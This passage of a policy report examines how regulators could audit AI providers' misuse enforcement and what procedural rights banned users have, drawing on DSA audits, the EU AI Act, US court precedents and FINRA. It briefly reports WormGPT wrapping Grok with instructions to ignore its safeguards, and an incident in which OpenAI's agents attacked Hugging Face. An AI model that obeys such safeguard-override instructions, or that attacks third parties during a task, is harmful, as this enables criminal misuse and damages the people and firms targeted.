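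Solarova and colleagues studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that auditors used inconsistent methods and examined the algorithms in little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. Those techniques check a control at one moment, so they suit an accounting ledger better than a system that changes every week, and an AI provider's filter is more like the changing system.

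The DSA also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's database (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the first 100 days. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found widespread inconsistencies, with the most at X. The study questions how reliable the data are because the platforms report on themselves.

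Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, examined Instagram's figures in more detail. In one period, Instagram's report listed nearly 18.0 million terminated accounts and the database listed 12.6 million. In the next period, the report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Inconsistent definitions are a more likely cause than deliberate under-reporting, because the gaps run in both directions and the report counts "terminations" while the database often refers to "restrictions". EY's audit found Instagram's moderation systems largely adequate but noted that the company had no fully standard process for reconciling the two sets of figures.

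An AI regulator can use this kind of consistency check with very little work. The number of bans in the enforcement record should match the number of accounts that the login system blocks, and the number of appeals should match the number of appeal forms that users submitted. If the numbers don't match, the regulator would know that the record is incomplete without having to read any files.

The DSA already covers some misuse enforcement. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes data on its moderation of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search and the Sora video generator, among other services. The letter does not list the API, which Halden used. The DSA's annual audit applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. A database of restrictions also omits cases where a provider decided not to act.

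### What the EU can demand from AI companies

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission broader powers to inspect companies that make general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which is one way a regulator might hear about a two-minute target.

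*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documents that the law requires a company to draw up, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when that information is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for the gravest dangers from the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission's access can include the source code, the model's weights and the servers that run it, and can exceed the access that the company's own employees have. A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures first, including keeping a model off the market. It can impose fines for up to five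 years after the conduct, so if a provider deleted its enforcement decisions after one year, the Commission would lack that evidence for the remaining four.

The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access to a model. That protects a model test from interference, but it would ruin a test of misuse enforcement, because the provider's filters need the logs. To test enforcement, the regulator would instead need to keep secret that it owns the planted account, which has to look and behave like any other customer's.

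The regulation is about evaluating models and does not mention files on customers. The Commission could probably use Article 91 to obtain such files if they showed how a provider limits a systemic risk, such as customers seeking help with biological weapons, but this would be difficult for Halden's bank fraud. The Commission would also struggle with the volume. Its model-evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and reading 300,000 random conversations would occupy all of them for about two months.

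### State laws and embedded evaluators in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, the 2025 law on the most capable AI models, relies mainly on disclosure. Companies design their own safety practices and publish information about them, which government bodies can check. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and consider it a good first step because it produces evidence for later laws while leaving the technical choices to the companies.

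California's law is weak on verification. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found no requirement for independent audits and no dedicated regulator. The legislature had considered amendments that would have added third-party assessments, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without such assessments, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its reasoning is sound, because an official who sees only a company's published account can act on little besides obvious contradictions.

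*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes later state laws that add some checking. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but only of catastrophic risks. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, sets up a system for approving independent evaluators but does not require any company to hire one.

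AI companies have voluntarily given some outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

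Kalkar and colleagues think that disputes over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence, and that the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in who gets this work, but their concern is reasonable given that the NASD could suppress the results of the economist it hired. Redactions would be more justified in an audit of misuse enforcement, because the report would contain users' conversations and details that would help criminals avoid the filter. A regulator could allow redactions in the public version and require the full report for itself.

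Kalkar and colleagues describe embedding evaluators as a way to give them access to models before release. Someone with an employee's access could probably read enforcement files too, but only if the agreement allowed it. No existing arrangement gives an outsider the job of reopening an ordinary customer's case at an AI provider.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What it covers of misuse enforcement |
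| --- | --- | --- |
| DSA audits | Private firm that the platform hires | Moderation on very large platforms |
| DSA database | Anyone | Restrictions on online platforms, but no decisions to do nothing |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and experts it appoints | Possibly misuse that creates a systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Government bodies, with no required audit | Nothing on ordinary customer sanctions |
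| Illinois law, from 2028 | Independent auditor | Catastrophic risks only |
| Embedded evaluators | METR and others, by agreement | Not the stated purpose |

### Protecting the people in the sample

Auditing enforcement requires strangers to read private conversations. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how companies train models. Re-reviewing 300 bans exposes at most a few hundred people, all of whom already have a file. Reviewing random traffic is a much bigger intrusion, because nearly all of the 300,000 conversations would belong to people who did nothing wrong.

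Software can do most of that reading. Suppose the regulator runs its own classifier inside the provider's systems that catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else. People would then read about 1,500 conversations instead of 300,000, and the chance of finding at least one case of misuse would fall only from 95 to 93 percent. The classifier has to come from outside the provider, because a copy of the provider's own filter would miss the same frauds.

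Brundage and colleagues suggest other protections that companies already use for trade secrets, such as showing sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Removing names from files before examiners see them would also help protect users.

A government that can open any conversation could search for its critics under the pretext of an audit. Examiners should therefore receive randomly selected files and should not be able to search by name or topic. The law could also forbid them to pass on what they read, with a narrow exception for threats to life. These limits would make some audits less effective, since an examiner who suspected a particular customer would need a separate legal power to look, but the protection seems worth it.

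### Who pays the auditor

DSA platforms hire their own auditors, and a firm that depends on a platform's fees may hesitate to criticise it, a danger Solarova and colleagues call "audit capture". They mention rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly as alternatives policymakers have overlooked. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They would also standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

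An investigator can depend financially on the company it investigates even if it charges no fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. The inquiry used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An investigator that cannot afford the work without the subject's help has to worry about whether it will get that help for the next inquiry, though this doesn't show that METR held back.

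Under its rules, the Commission considers shared ownership and staff when it appoints an expert, along with any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them, perhaps because few people know the subject and have never worked for an AI provider.

For misuse enforcement, the simplest solution is for the regulator to employ the examiners, as the CFTC does, and pay for them with a levy on all providers. A former bank investigator could re-read fraud cases after some training, because the work does not require the rare skills needed to evaluate a new model. Private specialists would still be useful for planting accounts and testing filters, provided the regulator chose and paid them.

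Independent auditors may also not see everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now even a good audit of an enforcement record would have to assume that the provider had not carefully hidden part of it.

### When a count becomes a target

If a regulator or the press judges providers by the number of accounts they ban, providers will find ways to ban more, most easily by targeting fake sign-ups, which software creates in bulk. Instagram's removals show how much one category can affect a total. In its second DSA report, spam made up 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals. In the third, spam fell to 5.2 million and the total to 12.1 million. Neither total is much evidence of how well Instagram dealt with harassment or terrorism.

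A company's definitions can also inflate its counts even when it doesn't intend to mislead. In its DSA report, OpenAI lists warnings to users under a heading for suspensions, and it counts each action separately when several apply to one piece of content. OpenAI discloses both choices, but a reader who compared only the totals with another company's would still draw the wrong conclusion.

Error rates are better measures than ban totals, but a provider can improve them in the wrong way too. Suppose the provider in the example with one million accounts raises its filter's threshold, so that the filter catches 500 misusers instead of 900 and wrongly flags 500 other accounts instead of 4,995. If reviewers are as accurate as before, the results change as follows:

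| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justified bans | 810 | 450 |
| Wrongful bans | 250 | 25 |
| Misusers whose alerts reviewers closed | 90 | 50 |
| Misusers the filter never flagged | 100 | 500 |
| All missed misusers | 190 | 550 |

An auditor who sampled only the record would see fewer wrongful bans and fewer wrongly closed alerts, and might conclude that enforcement had improved, even though almost three times as many misusers would escape. The higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake, since it does reduce wrongful bans, but the regulator can judge the trade-off only if it also measures the misuse that the filter misses.

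A regulator should therefore never reward a provider for one number alone. It could publish the wrongful-ban rate from re-reviewed files next to the detection rate from planted accounts, since a provider that improves one by changing its threshold will usually worsen the other. It should also change the planted frauds every year and keep them secret. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose their own measures, rather than check the ones a company has picked, and to protect those measures against gaming. Ban totals are still worth collecting, because a sudden eightfold rise like Anthropic's is a good reason for examiners to ask questions.

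## Rights of sanctioned users and legal limits on delegation

A regulator can learn how often a provider's bans are wrong by re-reviewing a sample of them. This does not help wrongly banned customers outside the sample, so they need rights of their own. The closest American precedent concerns a Dallas securities dealer who lost his telephone lines.

### Harold Silver's wires

In 1958 Harold Silver ran two small securities firms that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. He dealt in securities that traders bought and sold by telephone, so he needed a constant supply of price quotes. Ten member firms agreed to give him private lines to their trading desks, and that summer the exchange temporarily approved them. On 12 February 1959 the exchange told its members to disconnect him. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to find out why, but the exchange repeatedly refused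 to give its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), Silver sued the exchange under antitrust law for cutting him off from its members. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority called this a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, which is normally illegal whatever the motive. The exchange replied that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 obliged it to police its members, including their dealings with outsiders. The Court agreed that it had this duty, but held that the duty excused a boycott only as far as necessary to make the Act work. Nothing in the Act required the exchange to cut Silver off without telling him the charge or letting him answer it, so the exchange lost. The Court did not examine whether the exchange had good reasons to distrust him.

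Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that a proven swindler could now collect triple damages because nobody had given him a hearing. The majority thought courts could not reliably determine afterwards what a hearing would have changed. It also expected the accused's reply to clear up many cases in which the exchange had heard only one side. A reply can be easy to check, as when the reviewer asked Halden's owner for a contract with any of the four banks.

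When its API key stops working, a company that builds its product on an AI model is in much the same position as Silver. The firm that complained on Hacker News did not know why it had been suspended either.

Its legal position is weaker than Silver's, though. He lost his lines because competitors acted together, whereas US law generally lets a single company choose its own customers. The precedent has also become narrower. In 1963 the SEC could not review an exchange's individual decisions, and the majority said that a case with such review might be decided differently. Congress added that power in 1975. Ten years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a retailer was not illegal merely because the retailer got no hearing. The retailer had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the retailer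 needed to compete. Today the rule would mainly create legal risk for AI providers that agreed among themselves to shut somebody out.

The Court's reasoning is still a good guide for legislators, especially on bans of rivals. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API for breaking its rule against building competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Either way, such a ban protects the provider's business and has little to do with fraud or weapons. If a law shielded providers from lawsuits over enforcement, they would have a reason to describe these bans as safety measures. The Court's approach would shield only bans that serve the law's purpose. An auditor could also review every ban of a competing AI developer, since there are few of them.

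### When a private ban becomes the government's act

The US Constitution guarantees due process, roughly notice and a fair hearing, but only against the government. A banned user would first have to prove "state action", meaning that the ban legally counts as the government's act. FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a decision by one of its hearing officers, applies this test to a broker and treats it as a question to settle before any due process claim.

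Heavy regulation is rarely enough to turn a private company's decision into a government act. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company had cut off a customer without a hearing. The company held a state licence, had a near-monopoly and had filed its disconnection rule with the state regulator, but the Supreme Court treated the disconnection as a private act. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) added that the government is responsible for a private decision if it coerces the decision, or encourages it so strongly that the choice is in effect the government's.

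Under these cases, Halden's ban would be private action if the law required only a competent fraud team and let the provider choose whom to ban. It would be state action if an official ordered it. A law that listed the conduct requiring a ban and fined the provider each time it failed to ban someone would fall between the two, and a court might well find state action. So a legislature that wants delegated enforcement to stay private has to leave individual decisions to the provider.

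Users then have no constitutional protection, and any procedural rights must come from a statute. Congress gave brokers such rights. *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, quotes the law, which requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the accused, let them defend themselves and keep a record. Customers of AI providers have no comparable protection.

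### Searches that the state requires

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and does not apply to private companies that act for their own reasons, such as a provider that reads its logs to protect its business. It can apply when the law requires the provider to read them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted other tests. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had done so much to encourage them. It then upheld the programme as reasonable for the sake of safety.

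The leading case on online material is *United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. AOL's filter had matched one of an email's four attached images to a known image of child abuse. AOL closed the account and sent the whole email to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened all four attachments. The court held that NCMEC counted as a government entity or agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman still lost, because later rulings found that NCMEC had relied on the law in good faith.

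Suppose the Halden analyst reads twelve messages and sends the police the entire log. Officers can probably read the same twelve without a warrant, since they learn nothing she had not already seen, but under *Ackerman* they should get a warrant before they open the rest. Appeals courts disagree about whether the police may open a file that only software has matched. Fraud classifiers are far less reliable than image matching, so having a person read the evidence before the provider reports it also makes any later prosecution safer from legal challenge.

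Congress mostly avoided this Fourth Amendment problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. Delegated enforcement cannot fully copy that solution because its purpose is to have providers look for misuse. Banks must monitor their customers, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no Fourth Amendment right in their bank records. The Court has not ruled on chatbot conversations, which are more like email, and a federal appeals court protected email in 2010. The safest law would set a performance standard, such as catching most frauds planted as tests, and let providers decide what to scan and how. Courts might not accept even this, since *Skinner* covered searches that the government encouraged but did not require.

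The audit raises a more direct difficulty because state examiners are part of the government. Providers have some protection of their own. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. An AI law should give providers the same chance to contest an examiner's demand.

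Users have more at stake when examiners read a random sample of traffic without suspecting anyone. Courts sometimes allow searches without suspicion if their main purpose is not ordinary crime-fighting. A public hospital in Charleston failed to meet that standard in 2001, after it had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police. A rule against examiners sharing what they read, except to save a life, would therefore protect privacy and help the audit survive in court.

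### Private nondelegation and the Alpine case

US courts also limit how much public power Congress can give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission set them. Under the resulting doctrine, private nondelegation, a private body may help to regulate if a public agency supervises it and makes the final decisions. The doctrine then went unused for so long that the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) called it "dead to both academia and the courts", though the comment suggested that the Alpine lawsuit could revive it.

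In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money, traded without permission and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, stop the conduct and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued it in federal court that October. In April 2023 FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel the firm. It had concluded that Alpine violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. An expulsion in the fast-track case would have taken effect immediately, before any SEC review.

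According to *FINRA Under Fire*, an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Alpine argued in court that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much power with too little supervision, and if it is part of the government, its hearing officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

In a two-to-one decision on 22 November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled only that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA cannot expel a member before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before then but let the fast-track case continue. The majority noted that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, and suggested that a case under federal securities law might be harder to defend. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the whole proceeding.

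On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case. The same day, FINRA proposed a rule change that would delay expulsions and similarly severe sanctions until the SEC had finished its review or the firm had given up its right to one, FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reported. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body fully subordinate to the SEC, and that SEC review of its decisions does not turn FINRA's proceedings into government action. She also held that the jury-trial claim belonged in an appeals court, Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal.

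Alpine's separate request for SEC review of the original sanctions, filed on 7 April 2025, has moved slowly. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time*, the agency had twice extended the deadlines at Alpine's request before a lapse in government funding halted the case in October 2025. In June 2026 the docket, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, still listed only scheduling orders and extensions. A rule that no expulsion takes effect until the agency has reviewed it strongly protects the accused, but it can let a firm that is cheating its customers continue for more than a year.

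### The 2026 argument over a FINRA for AI

The *Alpine* ruling gave opponents of an AI version of FINRA a constitutional argument. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that a private regulator exercises public power without accountability unless it is closely supervised, and that close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. He would have several private evaluators, each under an existing federal agency, compete on research, testing and auditing. An agency would make any decision that forces disclosure, imposes sanctions or excludes a company from the market, or would review it promptly, under fixed deadlines, before it took effect.

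Frazier acknowledges the case for delegation. In the abstract of his longer paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government has limited expertise in AI and moves too slowly to keep up with it.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, rejects the model entirely. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief against FINRA in another case. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, in most cases with the Senate's consent. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law without such an appointment, so Morgan considers FINRA unconstitutional and thinks an AI regulator built the same way would be too. Judge Walker had found a similar argument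 persuasive in *Alpine*.

Judge Howell's opinion is the fullest recent reply. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her finding that no FINRA employee or board member is "an officer of the United States". She reasoned that the SEC can change FINRA's rules and its individual decisions, and that the SEC itself keeps people out of the market, acting on FINRA's recommendation. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, called that review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on the record FINRA compiled. His point has some force, since a reviewer who sees only one side's file will probably overturn little, even with the power to overturn everything.

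Defenders also disagree over timing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* proposes a voluntary start and argues that the constitutional questions become serious once membership is compulsory. Congress did not make most brokers join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. In the case of Eric Smith, the brokerage founder who never registered with FINRA, Judge Eric Murphy asked whether the government can make people give up a jury trial as a condition of entering a trade. He left the question open, and other firms are still raising it.

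Most of these objections are much weaker against a provider that bans its own customers. The provider decides who may use its product, and a banned customer can go to a competitor, whereas a firm that FINRA expels cannot deal in securities anywhere in the country.

| Objection | Provider that bans its own customers | Industry body that firms must join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private nondelegation | Weak, unless one provider's ban binds the others | Strong if exclusion takes effect before an agency reviews it |
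| Appointments Clause | Very weak | Serious, though Judge Howell rejected it |
| Due process | Applies if officials order or compel the ban | Applies if courts treat the body as a state actor, which Judge Howell refused to do |
| Jury trial | May limit the regulator's fines on the provider | May limit the body's own fines |
| Fourth Amendment | Strong if the law compels scanning | Arises if the body demands users' conversations |
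| Free speech | Strong if officials choose whom to ban for their views | The same |

The jury-trial objection comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges. A regulator that wanted to fine a provider for running a careless fraud team might also have to go to court. That would slow the use of the backstop power, which is another reason to rely mainly on orders to improve.

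Frazier's rule on sanctions makes sense for the case he is writing about, AI companies that lose the right to release a model. It would be unworkable if it covered customers, since an agency would have to review tens of thousands of bans a day. A few customer sanctions come closer to Frazier's case, such as a ban that every provider copied or one that closed a business. López-Bermúdez, in *Between Contract and Command*, takes a similar middle position on FINRA, keeping its enforcement but adding a fresh outside review for expulsions and for cases against people who never joined.

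### Government pressure over whom to serve

A regulator with power over a provider can influence which users the provider bans without ordering any bans. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervised insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing views the officials dislike.

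An AI regulator would have the same leverage. It could offer to ignore a bad audit if the provider banned an unpopular campaign group. The group would find this hard to prove, since it would see only a notice that it had broken the usage policy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials over the removal of their posts, but the suit failed because they could not trace particular removals to the officials. Even with proof, the group might recover nothing from the official. In 2025 a federal appeals court gave Vullo immunity because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

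Usage policies forbid a lot of lawful speech, and a private company is free to refuse to help with it. A law that required the company to ban people for that speech would be censorship. The legal duty to enforce should therefore cover only crimes and narrowly defined dangers, and the rest of the usage policy should remain a matter of contract.

Pressure can also push a provider to serve someone, as the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon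 case* (2026). The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

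A government may choose its suppliers, so the dispute is not a direct precedent for regulating misuse. But delegated enforcement relies on providers having much the same control over the model that the government called a risk. A provider that has lost defence work over its usage policy may also hesitate to enforce that policy against other agencies.

Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies, so a president could dismiss an AI regulator who refused to pressure a provider. This removal power partly answers Morgan's complaint that nobody accountable controls the enforcers, but it makes political pressure easier. A legislature could require officials to put any request about a named customer in writing, require the provider to keep it in the enforcement record, and have the requests published after a delay. It could also bar the regulator from ordering a ban without going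 to court.

### What European users can demand

EU law gives users rights against the company itself, so they do not have to show state action. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends a user must give them the statement of reasons described earlier. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone.

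A user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, and the user pays nothing or a small fee. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The user can also go to court at any stage. These rights let a user reopen an individual decision, while the annual audits check whether the system as a whole works.

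The rights to complain and to take a dispute to an outside body apply to "online platforms", which store material for their users and spread it to the public. Private chatbot conversations and API requests are usually not public, so these rights probably don't apply to many AI bans, and Halden's owner could not have used them.

EU data protection law may reach further. It restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person, and entitles that person to have a human reconsider them. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. It might reach the same conclusion about an AI provider whose analysts clear an alert every two minutes. However, the protection covers people rather than companies, and it is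 less clear that losing access to a chatbot is as serious as losing a job.

Sanctioned American users depend mostly on the recourse each company offers. Anthropic has an appeal form and publishes how many bans it reverses. The campaign site No AI Lockout, in *Public Data. Public Sources*, notes that OpenAI lets users appeal through its support service but publishes no comparable table of outcomes.

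### Minimum procedures

A law on delegated enforcement could give every sanctioned customer a few rights without requiring a full hearing for each ban. Notice is the least burdensome of these. The provider should tell the customer about any sanction, including a switch to a weaker model that the customer might not detect, and should normally warn a business before cutting it off, so that it can find the employee or end user responsible. The provider should notify only the customer until the decision is final. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* reports claims by two firms that business partners dropped them soon after FINRA published its charges, before any hearing.

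The reasons should identify the rule and describe the conduct clearly enough for the customer to answer. The provider could tell Halden's owner that his account had sent messages in the names of four banks, asking people to move their savings. It need not tell him that a shared payment card exposed his other accounts, since that would only help him hide the next ones. In Silver's case, the Supreme Court addressed a similar concern about informants by suggesting that the exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses.

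A person who took no part in the ban should decide the appeal, and should be able to consider new evidence and reverse the ban. Software can still close accounts that were obviously created in bulk, provided that a human decides any appeal.

Appeals need deadlines because a ban harms the user while the appeal is pending. FINRA barred Frank Black, a broker since 1971, from the industry for life, and he appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The bar stayed in force for more than four years before the SEC set it aside in December 2023, partly because FINRA had handed over its notes too late. In June 2025, almost ten years after first accusing him, FINRA dropped the charges that the SEC had sent back. It would be reasonable to give an AI provider a week to answer an individual and two working days to answer a business whose service has stopped. If the provider misses the deadline, it should restore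 access unless a reviewer certifies that doing so would be dangerous.

An outside appeal is the most expensive right, so the law has to ration it. About 356,000 of the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 had not succeeded when the company published its figures. If one in twenty went to an outside body, and each case took an hour, the body would need about 21 full-time reviewers for this one provider. A small fee, refunded to users who win, would discourage operators of fake accounts. Businesses that depend on the model should come first. The outside reviewer should be able to look beyond the provider's own file, a power Kennedy thinks SEC review lacks. Its decision on whether the customer broke the rule should bind the provider. The provider could still refuse a customer for other lawful reasons if it states them openly.

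When a customer seems to be planning an attack, seeking help with a biological weapon or emptying victims' accounts, the provider should suspend him immediately and explain later. In Silver's case the majority expected that an exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough to protect investors. Stewart replied that some cases would require action before a hearing, and for AI he is probably right. A named senior employee should approve each emergency suspension, and a second person should review it within a day or two. The customer should then receive notice and reasons, though the provider could delay them further if they would endanger someone or warn a suspect whom the police are investigating. Examiners should read every case of further delay, because a provider could claim an emergency to avoid explaining itself.

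## Users who move between providers, and proposals for an industry-wide body

A banned customer who loses every appeal can still open an account with another provider, because each ban covers only one company's service. An auditor could therefore approve a provider's whole enforcement record while the people it banned continued their misuse on other services.

### Where a banned customer can go

After the 30 March ban, Halden's owner can sign up with a rival provider, which knows nothing about him. He can buy access from a reseller, who lets other people send requests through the reseller's accounts with a provider. Or he can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on his own machine.

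OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 describes a user with an account linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan the smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which suggests that the work had gone ahead with other tools.

Some groups make a business of reselling access to AI models. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139, which had collected customers' leaked login details, used them to reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud, and resold the access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. It said that one reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts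 at once. If a provider bans one of those accounts, the reseller opens another, so the provider's ban total rises but no one loses access.

In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One sent its requests to xAI's Grok with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could at least close the account behind the Grok version, but the Mixtral version didn't depend on an account with Mistral.

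The clearest evidence of harm from open-weight models concerns child abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts said that offenders were taking freely available models and training them further on abuse material. Evidence about other crimes is thinner, and some of it has been misleading. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Nobody knows what share of misuse involves downloaded models, because no provider can see how they are used.

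Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that criminals may turn to open-weight models as the gap to the best closed ones shrinks. One reason is that a weaker model can partly catch up by using more computing power on each answer. They cite a technique that brought a small open model from Alibaba level with OpenAI's o3-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Both examples come from tests rather than crimes, but the argument applies to Halden with little need for such techniques, since any recent model can easily write a polite message from a bank. A ban does more against misuse that needs the strongest models, such as a complicated break-in.

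### How disciplined financial advisers come back

Brokerage firms have a similar problem with employees they dismiss. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as a settlement with a customer or a regulator's sanction. Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct then lost their jobs, and 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. If the other half kept their jobs, about 72 percent of the whole group were still working as advisers a year later. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

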